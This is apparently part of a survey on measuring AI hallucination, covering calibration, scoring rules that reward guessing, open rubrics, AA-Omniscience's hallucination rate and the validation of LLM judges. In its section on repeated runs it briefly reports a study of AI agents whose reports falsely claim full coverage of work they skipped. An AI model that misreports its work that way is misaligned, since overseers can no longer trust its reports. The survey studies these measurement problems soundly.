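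Hedges need to appear where an answer is more likely to be wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged from a written message whether a "worker" had correctly placed a puzzle piece. The table shows how confident the messages sounded and how much higher people rated correct placements than wrong ones, both on 100-point scales.

| Message | Apparent confidence | Correct minus wrong |
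|---|---|---|
| Generic | 85.5 | −0.1 |
| Described | 85.7 | 16.8 |
| Hedged | 58.5 | 27.7 |
| Self-hedged | 56.6 | 8.8 |

The hedged messages helped people about as much as seeing the board did (26.6 points). The "self-hedged" messages sounded just as unsure but helped much less. Only 42 people saw the self-hedged messages, in an exploratory part of the study, so the exact difference is uncertain. The result still shows that a cautious tone can lower trust without doing much to help people tell which messages to trust.

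People may also fail to notice that an answer has misled them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who had help judging claims reported an average confidence above 0.6 even when their judgements were wrong.

### Calibration and individual claims

Calibration describes a group of answers. If a model gives ten answers, each with a stated confidence of 90%, and nine are right, it is perfectly calibrated on those ten, but one answer is still false. Readers can't tell which one from the stated confidence, so they still need evidence for any particular claim they depend on.

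A model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in one subject. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers, and gets all 50 history answers right but only 40 of the 50 medicine answers. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so its overall calibration error is zero, but it is overconfident about medicine.

A model can also seem careful by hedging everything. Liu and Cohan score how closely a model's wording matches its confidence as 1 − |assertiveness − confidence|, averaged so that every level of confidence counts equally. They call this "faithful calibration", which is unrelated to faithfulness to a source. Their baseline for wording unrelated to confidence is 0.5, and a model that always sounds completely certain does get that score. But a model that makes every answer sound 50% sure scores 0.75, because its wording is off by 0.25 on average. Neither model's wording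 helps a reader decide which answers to check, and its AUROC would be 0.5 in both cases.

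## How does the scoring rule change what a model claims?

A model that is unsure of an answer can guess or abstain. Which choice scores higher depends on the points a test gives for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. Developers compare versions of a model by their test scores, so a test that rewards guessing favours the versions that guess.

### Guessing under accuracy scoring

Most tests report accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly. A correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average, so guessing never lowers the expected score and raises it whenever p is above zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, that abstaining is never the best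 response under this kind of scoring, whatever a test-taker believes about the right answer.

They compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

In the first test, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5 mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5 mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5 mini was therefore less accurate in the first test because it abstained, not because it was less able to answer correctly.

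Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten benchmarks behind four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and even there a guess may score higher. WildBench uses LLM judges to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user might get 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply containing hallucinations might get 5 or 6.

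### Open rubrics

Penalizing wrong answers is an old remedy, familiar from school exams. Kalai and colleagues propose including the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model with a probability p of being right earns an average of p points by answering and t by abstaining, so it should answer only if p is greater than t.

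The same rule can be written as a penalty for wrong answers. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a correct answer, −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. All the scores are adjusted in the same way, so the best choice stays the same. The table applies the penalty form to a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
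|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | Abstain |

No single confidence threshold suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. If the prompt does not state the penalty for errors, a model has to guess it and may lose marks if that guess is wrong. When the prompt states the penalty, the same questions can test knowledge at a threshold of 0 and caution at 0.9. The rule helps only a model that can estimate reasonably well how likely it is to be right.

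### Errors that begin in pretraining

Accuracy scoring may explain why developers have not trained models to stop guessing, but it does not explain why models produce false statements. Kalai and colleagues trace those statements to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. They argue that a pretrained model would make errors even if every statement in that text were true.

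Their proof relates writing to a simpler task, deciding whether a statement is valid:

1. Take a mixture that is half valid statements from the training text and half plausible false ones, chosen at random.
2. Use the language model as a classifier. If there are |E| plausible false statements in total, count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
3. Measure how often this classifier is wrong.

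They prove that

error rate of the model's own text ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The term δ compares two totals for the statements that the classifier accepts: the probability that the model gives them and the share that they have in the training distribution. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero.

If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the classifier can't do better than chance on dates for that person. It is wrong about half the time, and doubling this gives an error rate near 100%. The |V|/|E| term hardly lowers the bound, because each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one. In an earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different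 wrong dates in three attempts.

The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data gives an estimate of how many facts a model is missing. If many facts appear only once, many more probably never appear. For example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because training texts mention capitals many times. McCabe and colleagues used the same reasoning to correct semantic entropy for answers that a small sample had missed.

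The bound applies to a model that still imitates its training text, and later training can teach the model to abstain, so the bound doesn't prove that chatbots must hallucinate. The argument about rare facts also doesn't explain why models often fabricate references, since most publications appear several times, for example on personal websites and in other papers' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest a separate, plausible cause, which is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

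### The four-model experiment

In February 2026 the researchers tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. They used a simple consistency filter. A model answers a question twice and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, the program returns the first answer; otherwise it abstains.

Four models were run on all the SimpleQA questions, with and without the filter. The prompt either left out the scoring rule or included it. Each cell shows the average score before and after adding the filter.

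| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

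The first column of scores is ordinary accuracy. The filter lowered it for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the filter. Judging by the first two columns together, the filter also cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, while reducing its correct answers by seven per 100 questions.

When the prompt stated the rule, the filter raised every score. The filter also helped under a penalty that the prompt didn't mention (second column). Stating the rule mainly improved the models' scores without the filter. Grok 4's unfiltered score with a penalty of 1, for instance, rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

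The prompt for the third column told the models never to abstain, so the program instead had each model choose the better of its two answers. The gain of one or two points in that column therefore shows the value of a second attempt, not of withholding doubtful answers.

The researchers also tried penalties of 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception, but not nearly enough. Without the filter, all four had negative scores at both penalties, so a model that abstained on every question would have scored higher.

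### Objections to open rubrics

Some tests already penalise hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the main benchmarks need to change too, because a few such tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing. Suppose two models have the same knowledge, but one answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain and the other always guesses. The model that guesses will score higher on most benchmarks, even if a separate hallucination test penalises it.

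Web search and larger models may also bring accuracy close to 100%, leaving little to guess about. One reply is that some questions will always be unanswerable, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public. This seems right, but it matters less for tests that contain only answerable questions.

They also concede that a test without a confidence threshold is closer to real use, because users rarely state one, and that sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstaining leaves no place for a useful hedge, such as "I would guess" before an answer.

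A more serious problem is that models may not follow the stated rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) summarises several earlier studies that suggest this. In one, by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, which would fit the rule only if it gave nearly half of its answers less than a 10% chance of being right. In another, by Wang and colleagues, the abstention rate hardly changed with the size of the penalty.

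### Moon's test of open models

Moon tested this directly on 12 open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: three training stages each of OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Because the models are closely related, they provide less evidence than 12 independent models would. Each model answered the same 500 trivia questions at several thresholds. In half the conditions, the prompt also contained the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average abstention rate.

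| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should have made the models more cautious. The line had a large effect even when the prompt contained no scoring rule.

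Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, without the extra line, the models abstained 35% of the time with one paraphrase of the rule and 10% with another. With no threshold, but with permission to say "I don't know", they abstained 55% of the time.

Moon also looked for cases where a model declined a question at a low threshold but answered it at a higher one. A model that follows the rule should never do this if its confidence stays the same. For example, a model that is 70% sure of an answer should give it at t = 0.5 and decline at t = 0.75 and above. Without the extra line, models made such contradictory decisions on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one model did so on 40.1%. In these cases the models broke the rule, unless the stated threshold itself changed their confidence, which the experiment can't rule out.

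The flat rates with the extra line are harder to interpret, because a model that gives every answer less than a 50% chance of being right should abstain at all three thresholds. The final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at t = 0.5, and when forced to answer those, it got 32% right. Its decisions may therefore have been consistent with its low confidence. But a later part of the study shows that a better estimate of that confidence would have let the models answer many more questions.

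#### Why a high abstention rate is not enough

An invented example shows what the abstention rate doesn't measure. Suppose two models each have a 95% chance of being right on each of 30 questions, 60% on each of another 30 and 20% on each of the remaining 40. Model A follows the threshold exactly. Model B answers ten randomly chosen questions, whatever the threshold. The scores use the penalty form of the rule.

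| Threshold | A abstains | A's expected score | B abstains | B's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | +0.33 | 90% | +0.01 |
| 0.75 | 70% | +0.24 | 90% | −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 70% | +0.15 | 90% | −0.36 |

Model B does not adjust to the scoring rule and declines most of the questions it could have answered well, yet it looks more cautious at every threshold. Moon therefore recommends that evaluators report the abstention rate, how the model's decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it answers.

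In the real test without the extra line, all 12 models scored below zero at t = 0.75, from −1.08 to −0.23, so they would have done better by always abstaining.

#### Separating confidence from the decision

A model can fail to follow the rule because it misjudges its chance of being right or because it doesn't compare that chance with the threshold. To separate these causes, Moon showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. For example, if the stated probability is 70%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of t = 0.5 but not at t = 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037.

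The smaller models did better, at 0.182, when the prompt described an unspecified quiz question rather than showing a real one. Some of them could apparently apply the rule in the abstract but not to their own answers. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 even with real questions. Yet with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold changed their actual abstention rates by only about three points.

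Moon then used a program, instead of the models, to decide which answers to release. The program estimated the chance that each answer was correct from P(True), the model's judgement of its own answer. It adjusted these estimates using questions with known answers, then released only the answers whose adjusted estimates were above the threshold.

| Threshold | Answered by models with the "I abstain" line | Correct | Released by the program | Correct |
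|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The program scored clearly better at 0.5, while at 0.75 the difference could be due to chance. At 0.9 it did slightly better, but both methods scored about the same as always abstaining. The program also depends on suitable practice questions. When Moon adjusted the estimates on one trivia dataset and used them on another with many obscure subjects, the program released too many answers at 0.75 and did worse than always abstaining.

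Training a model to follow the threshold was only partly successful. Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At an unfamiliar threshold of 0.3, it answered 17% of the questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at 0.5. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, with 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But the learned caution was fragile, since adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered at 0.75 to 93%.

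These results shouldn't be extended to the largest commercial models, which abstained more at higher thresholds in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 with the extra line changed abstention by −0.6 to +4.8 points in eight other open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

### AA-Omniscience

One widely used benchmark already penalises wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced *AA-Omniscience* at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. If C is the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong ones and N the number of questions, its main score is

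index = 100 × (C − W) / N.

This is the penalty rule with t = 0.5, multiplied by 100. A model that always abstains scores 0. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, only three models scored above zero in the original 2025 evaluation, and the best reached 4.8. Every other model tested would have scored at least as well by declining every question.

The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate:

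hallucination rate = W / (N − C).

The denominator contains only the questions that the model answered incorrectly, answered partially or declined to answer. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

#### Accurate models with high hallucination rates

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy. On 1 November 2026, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy, with 68% correct and an index of 46. These figures imply that about 22% of the model's responses were wrong. Of the 32% that were not correct, about 69% were therefore hallucinations by this definition.

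Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Per 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gave roughly nine more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones than Gemini 4 Carbon.

Which model scores higher depends on the penalty for an error. Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon when there is no penalty, but lower with the index's penalty of 1. The two would tie at a penalty of about 0.5 if their answers stayed the same. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

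The rate can also exaggerate a change between two models. On 1 September 2026, using the original questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, up from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. Accuracy had also risen, from 65.4% to 67.2%, so the share of all questions answered wrongly rose only from about 22.0% to 23.8%. The shares of correct and wrong answers rose by about the same amount, so the two models had the same index.

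#### Weak models with low hallucination rates

A model that knows little can get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer. The table compares two small models, also on the original questions, using results that Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 7 September. The shares of wrong answers and the second model's hallucination rate are calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Index | Hallucination rate |
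|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | 20% | −12 | 22% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 16% | 69% | −53 | 82% |

MiniCPM5-2B attempted only 29% of the questions and got half as many right as Qwen3.5 9B, but it has a far lower hallucination rate and a better index. When MiniCPM5-2B answered, it was wrong more than twice as often as it was right. Claude Fable 5.1 was right in about three-quarters of its attempts, despite its hallucination rate of 72.6%. A user who compared only hallucination rates would choose the wrong model for almost any question that needs an answer.

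An even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, had a hallucination rate of 1% in August 2026, the lowest of any model listed at the time. Its index was −1, while models of similar size scored between −70 and −89, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026). The hallucination rate and index together imply that it answered at most about 1% of the questions correctly. Declining to answer was probably its best option, but its low hallucination rate is almost no guide to what it knows.

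#### An odd incentive

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model gives more correct answers. Suppose a model answers 68 of 100 questions correctly and 22 wrongly, and declines ten. Its rate is 22 out of the 32 questions it did not answer correctly, or 69%. If it correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, the rate becomes 22/31, or 71%, although it has made no new mistakes.

Artificial Analysis now includes the hallucination rate in its overall ranking of models. Raschka reports that version 5.0 of the company's Intelligence Index weights accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 10% and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) at 5%. If both enter the total as plain percentages, the extra correct answer in this example adds 0.10 points for accuracy but subtracts 0.11 points for the higher hallucination rate. The model would score slightly better by declining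 a question that it could answer correctly. The simpler index of correct minus wrong answers avoids this problem, because a correct answer always raises the index.

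## How are automated graders validated against human judgement?

Every score in the previous sections depends on labels that mark answers as right, wrong or unsupported. Having people label thousands of answers is too slow and expensive, so researchers usually use a program, often another language model. Anyone who relies on the scores needs to know how often that program agrees with careful human readers and what kinds of mistakes it makes.

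### The validation procedure

A full validation has seven steps.

1. Fix the criterion. The researchers write down what counts as a hallucination, including awkward cases such as a true detail that the reference doesn't mention. The people and the grader must apply the same rule.
2. Draw a sample. It should resemble the answers that the grader will label in use, in subject, length and the models that wrote them. For *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models comply with the norms of research integrity, the researchers sampled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five ways of framing a request.
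3. Label independently and blind. At least two people label the same answers without seeing each other's labels or the grader's. Ideally they don't know which model wrote an answer either.
4. Measure how well the people agree. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, works for two people, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more. The three annotators in *SciIntBench* reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.878.
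5. Resolve disputes, by discussion, a third reader or a majority vote. Fan and colleagues, for example, tested SAFE against the consensus of two students.
6. Compare the grader with the resulting labels. Answers that the researchers used to tune the grader's prompt or threshold don't count, because the grader will look better on those.
7. Examine the direction of the errors. False positives and false negatives need separate counts, preferably for each subject and length of answer.

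Poor agreement between people in the fourth step limits every later step. If two careful people often disagree, the criterion is probably unclear, and no grader can match them both.

### A test on 900 answers

Valjakka and colleagues followed most of these steps. They drew 300 questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Three small open models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B) answered each question.

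The annotators judged factual correctness, checking outside sources where the reference was not enough. One annotator labelled all 900 answers and judged 401 to be hallucinations. A second independently labelled 300 of the 900, and the two annotators' agreement had a kappa of 0.808.

The researchers then gave seven LLM judges the same answers with different instructions. In the faithfulness prompt, they defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support, and told the judge not to use outside knowledge. In the factual-correctness prompt, they explained that a detail can be absent from the reference without contradicting it, and told the judge to flag only contradictions and false specific details. The table shows each judge's kappa with the main annotator, as a range across the three models that wrote the answers.

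| Judge | Faithfulness prompt | Factual-correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 0.62–0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19–0.53 | 0.63–0.77 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.39–0.59 | 0.60–0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.71–0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.38–0.57 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.21–0.38 | 0.43–0.61 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23–0.37 | 0.22–0.47 |

GPT-5.4's labels changed most between prompts. With the faithfulness prompt, it flagged 297 of Mistral's 300 answers, including 144 of the 147 that the annotator considered correct. Almost any full sentence contains something that a short reference does not support, so GPT-5.4 may have been following its instructions literally. The result therefore doesn't show that it is a weak judge. Claude Opus 4.7 produced similar labels with either prompt, which suggests that it read the faithfulness prompt more loosely. Valjakka and colleagues did not establish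 why the two models differed. They had no human labels for faithfulness, so they could not test which model followed that prompt better.

Some improvement is unsurprising, because the factual-correctness prompt contains the rules the annotators followed, but the change was large. One model went from near-chance to fairly good agreement on the same answers and labels, so a report that names the judge but omits its instructions leaves out much of what determines the result.

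### Which way the errors go

The graders fail in different ways, as seen in their total errors over all 900 answers. The table includes three older methods that do not use an LLM judge.

| Grader | Correct answers flagged (of 499) | Hallucinations missed (of 401) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, factual-correctness prompt | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 84 | 43 |
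| Claude Opus 4.7, factual-correctness prompt | 54 | 58 |
| Llama 3 8B, faithfulness prompt | 216 | 108 |
| Llama 3 8B, factual-correctness prompt | 26 | 260 |
| Strict entailment | 468 | 6 |
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 63 | 195 |
| BERTScore (similarity of embeddings) | 146 | 123 |

Llama 3 8B went from flagging too many answers to missing almost two-thirds of the hallucinations. Before the experiment, it and all the other judges had correctly labelled six simple test cases with the factual-correctness prompt, including a correct answer with a true extra detail. A few clear examples can show that a judge can follow the rule in simple cases, but not that it can apply the rule to real answers.

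The strict entailment method uses a specialised model to estimate the probability that the reference entails the whole answer, and flags the answer if that probability is below 0.5. Its kappa was only 0.03 to 0.05, because a reference of one or two words entails very little. Choosing the best threshold in hindsight, a probability of 0.01, raised kappa only to between 0.22 and 0.40.

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order and adjusts it for their lengths. If the reference is "Paris", the correct answer "The capital of France is Paris" shares one word out of six and scores 2/7, or 0.29. If the reference is that full sentence, the wrong answer "The capital of France is Lyon" shares five words out of six and scores 0.83, so any threshold that accepts the correct answer also accepts the wrong one.

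The choice of threshold also matters. Valjakka and colleagues cite four earlier papers on hallucination detectors that used ROUGE-L cut-offs of 0.3 or 0.5 to decide which answers were correct. On their own 900 answers, the best cut-offs were between 0.03 and 0.07. Higher cut-offs may suit models that answer in a word or two, but with full-sentence answers they would cause many correct answers to be labelled as hallucinations. A detector's published AUROC can therefore depend partly on the threshold used to label its test set.

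### Separating the criterion from the prompt's length

The factual-correctness prompt was also much longer than the faithfulness prompt, with a list of rules and a decision tree, and the longer instructions might have helped by themselves. To test this, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short version of the factual-correctness prompt and a structured version of the faithfulness prompt. GPT-5 mini labelled all 900 answers with each of the four prompts, and the table shows its kappa with the main annotator.

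| Criterion | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Factual correctness | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Changing the criterion raised kappa by 0.31 with short prompts and by 0.43 with structured ones. Structured prompts made little difference to agreement on factual correctness and lowered it on faithfulness. Changing the criterion altered 30% to 34% of the labels, while changing only the prompt format altered 4% to 10%. The improvement therefore came mainly from the criterion, at least for this judge.

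A second experiment tested the proposed explanation that the faithfulness prompt penalises true additions. Deleting the additions reduced the false-positive rate from 52.9% to 23.2%. Forty-five correct answers lost their flags and four gained one. These figures imply a sample of 138 correct answers, in which false positives fell from 73 to 32. Extra detail therefore accounts for more than half of the original false positives, but something else caused the rest.

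### How good are the human labels?

The two annotators disagreed on 29 of the 300 answers they both labelled. If they were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, each would be wrong on about 5% of the answers. The true error rate could be higher, because mistakes they both made would count as agreement.

With the factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5.4 disagreed with the main annotator on 33 of Llama's 300 answers, only slightly more often than the second annotator did on the shared sample. Counting disagreements can't establish who was right in those cases.

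How well a judge compares with a person depends on whether the answer is complete. The answering models had a word limit, and 258 of the 900 answers were cut off. On complete answers, Claude Opus 4.7 had a kappa of 0.81 with the main annotator, and the second annotator had 0.83. On the cut-off answers, the kappas were 0.58 and 0.75. The second annotator labelled only 87 of the cut-off answers, so the uncertainty is large, but the judge seems to do as well as a person on complete answers, which are easier to grade, and worse on cut-off ones.

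Complete answers show a similar trend. The three best judges disagreed with the main annotator on 4% to 5% of answers with at most 32 tokens, and on 18% to 19% of those with 96 or more. Good agreement on short answers is therefore weak evidence that a judge can grade long ones.

The experiment relied heavily on the main annotator, whose labels the researchers used throughout. They did not resolve the 29 disagreements, so they skipped the fifth step of the procedure. They also allowed the annotators to use AI tools to help check facts, though not as the only basis for a label. This could have moved the human labels closer to those of the LLM judges. There is no record of how often the annotators consulted outside sources.

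The test covered only English questions with short references, and the three models that wrote the answers were small, so the ranking of the judges may not hold elsewhere. The effect of the criterion is more likely to generalise, because it appeared in all three datasets for GPT-5 mini and follows from how the criteria are defined.

### Relabelling disputed cases

A grader sometimes disagrees with a benchmark because the benchmark is wrong. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, examined this possibility with two sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. Three experts had judged each summary for faithfulness to its article. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged the same summaries, each giving a reason for its verdict and quoting the first unsupported passage it found, if any.

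GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both agreed with the original label on 83% of the 235 summaries in QAGS-C and 85% of the 1,600 in SummEval. Two of the researchers relabelled all 41 disputed cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. When both models contradicted the original label, the two researchers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 in SummEval. With the new labels, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 86.0% to 90.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 87.7% to 96.2%.

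These results suggest that benchmarks can make models look worse than they are. However, although the adjudicators couldn't see each other's labels at first, they could see the original label and both models' reasons and quotations. This material might have swayed them, since Steyvers and colleagues found that people trust an answer more when it comes with a long explanation, even if the explanation doesn't help them spot errors.

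The published percentages make it possible to count how often the adjudicators chose "hallucinated" over both datasets.

| Models' output | Disputed cases | Labelled "hallucinated" by the adjudicators |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model quoted an unsupported passage | 101 | 94 (93%) |
| Neither model did | 40 | 13 (33%) |

In all 40 cases in the second row, the original experts had found a fault and neither model had. The adjudicators overruled the experts in two-thirds of these cases but almost never overruled a quotation.

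This could be because a quotation helps a reader find a genuine error, which the reader can then check against the article, or because it makes a borderline phrase look like an error. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons and quotations can influence adjudicators, but their design can't separate the two effects. A second pair of adjudicators could do so by relabelling the same cases without seeing the models' output. If they also found errors in most of the 101 cases, that would support the first explanation.

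Part of the rise in accuracy would also have occurred if the adjudicators had chosen labels at random. GPT-5 Mini had contradicted the original label in 33 of the 41 disputed cases in QAGS-C. With random choices, it would have been wrong in only 20 or 21 of them, and its accuracy would have risen to about 91.3%, slightly more than the researchers reported. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved by clearly more than random choices would explain, so the adjudicators did tend to prefer its verdicts, though this fits both explanations.

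Several other choices limit the result:

- The adjudicators used their own definitions of a hallucination, so the criterion was not fixed.
- If they still disagreed after discussion, a vote decided, and it included the original label and both models' labels. When the two models agreed with each other, they needed only one adjudicator on their side to win.
- The researchers never rechecked the summaries on which the models and the original label agreed. Any mistake that the experts shared with both models is still in the data.
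- They assumed that the remaining 142 disputed cases in SummEval would turn out like the first 100.

The study gives good reason to recheck old labels, and disagreement with a model is an efficient way to find suspicious ones. A fairer recheck would mix the disputed cases with some undisputed ones and hide all earlier verdicts until the adjudicators had given their own.

### Repeated runs

An LLM judge may also pass an answer in one run and fail the same answer in the next. Several studies from 2026 measured this inconsistency.

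*ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists of facts, had one judge score the same answers five times. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a judge read reports by AI agents that had not reviewed everything they were supposed to. The judge decided eight times whether each report admitted the gap, left it out or falsely claimed full coverage. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), an LLM judge called Luna decided twice whether answers met the criteria in a marking scheme. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked 25 judges whether statements from TruthfulQA were correct, then repeated the same prompt.

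| Study | Judge | Runs | Same result every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ListQA* | GPT-OSS-120B | 5 | 86–90% of 9,045 answers |
| *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 91% of 774 reports |
| *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* | Luna | 2 | 87% of 82 decisions |
| Bellibatlu and colleagues | 25 judges | 2 | 85–100% of 250 statements |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because a judge has more chances to change its verdict in eight runs than in two. The tasks also differ, and only the first and last involve grading facts about the world.

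The cases on which a grader changes its verdict tend to be borderline. Of the 69 reports on which Claude Opus 4.8 changed its verdict, 43 concerned the difference between leaving out a gap and falsely claiming full coverage. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also covers a model called Jev, which outputs a probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five runs on one test set, Jev changed its verdict on 2.9% of the decisions, all of which had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

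Random changes in individual scores mostly cancel out in an average. In *ListQA*, 10% to 14% of individual scores changed between runs, but no model's average moved by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single run may therefore be enough to estimate a model's overall score but not to decide whether a particular answer is acceptable. Averages can still be too uncertain to separate models with similar scores. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini repeated its grading ten times, and the uncertainty was about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

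### New wordings and new versions

Rewording a judge's instructions usually changes more verdicts than repeating them unchanged. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave each judge the same statement with two wordings of the instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They subtracted the agreement between the judge's verdicts on identical prompts, so that random changes would not count as an effect of the wording.

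On factual statements, rewording cost a further 5.7 percentage points of agreement on average. The effect varied widely, as these four judges show.

| Judge | Same verdict, identical prompt | Same verdict, reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.8% | 88.4% |
| Magistral Small | 94.4% | 80.4% |

Llama 3 8B is almost perfectly stable when the same prompt is repeated, but it changes more than one verdict in ten when the prompt is reworded. Larger judges were not reliably more stable. Among three Qwen3 models, rewording reduced stability by 6.0 points at 8 billion parameters, 4.2 at 14 billion and 4.4 at 32 billion.

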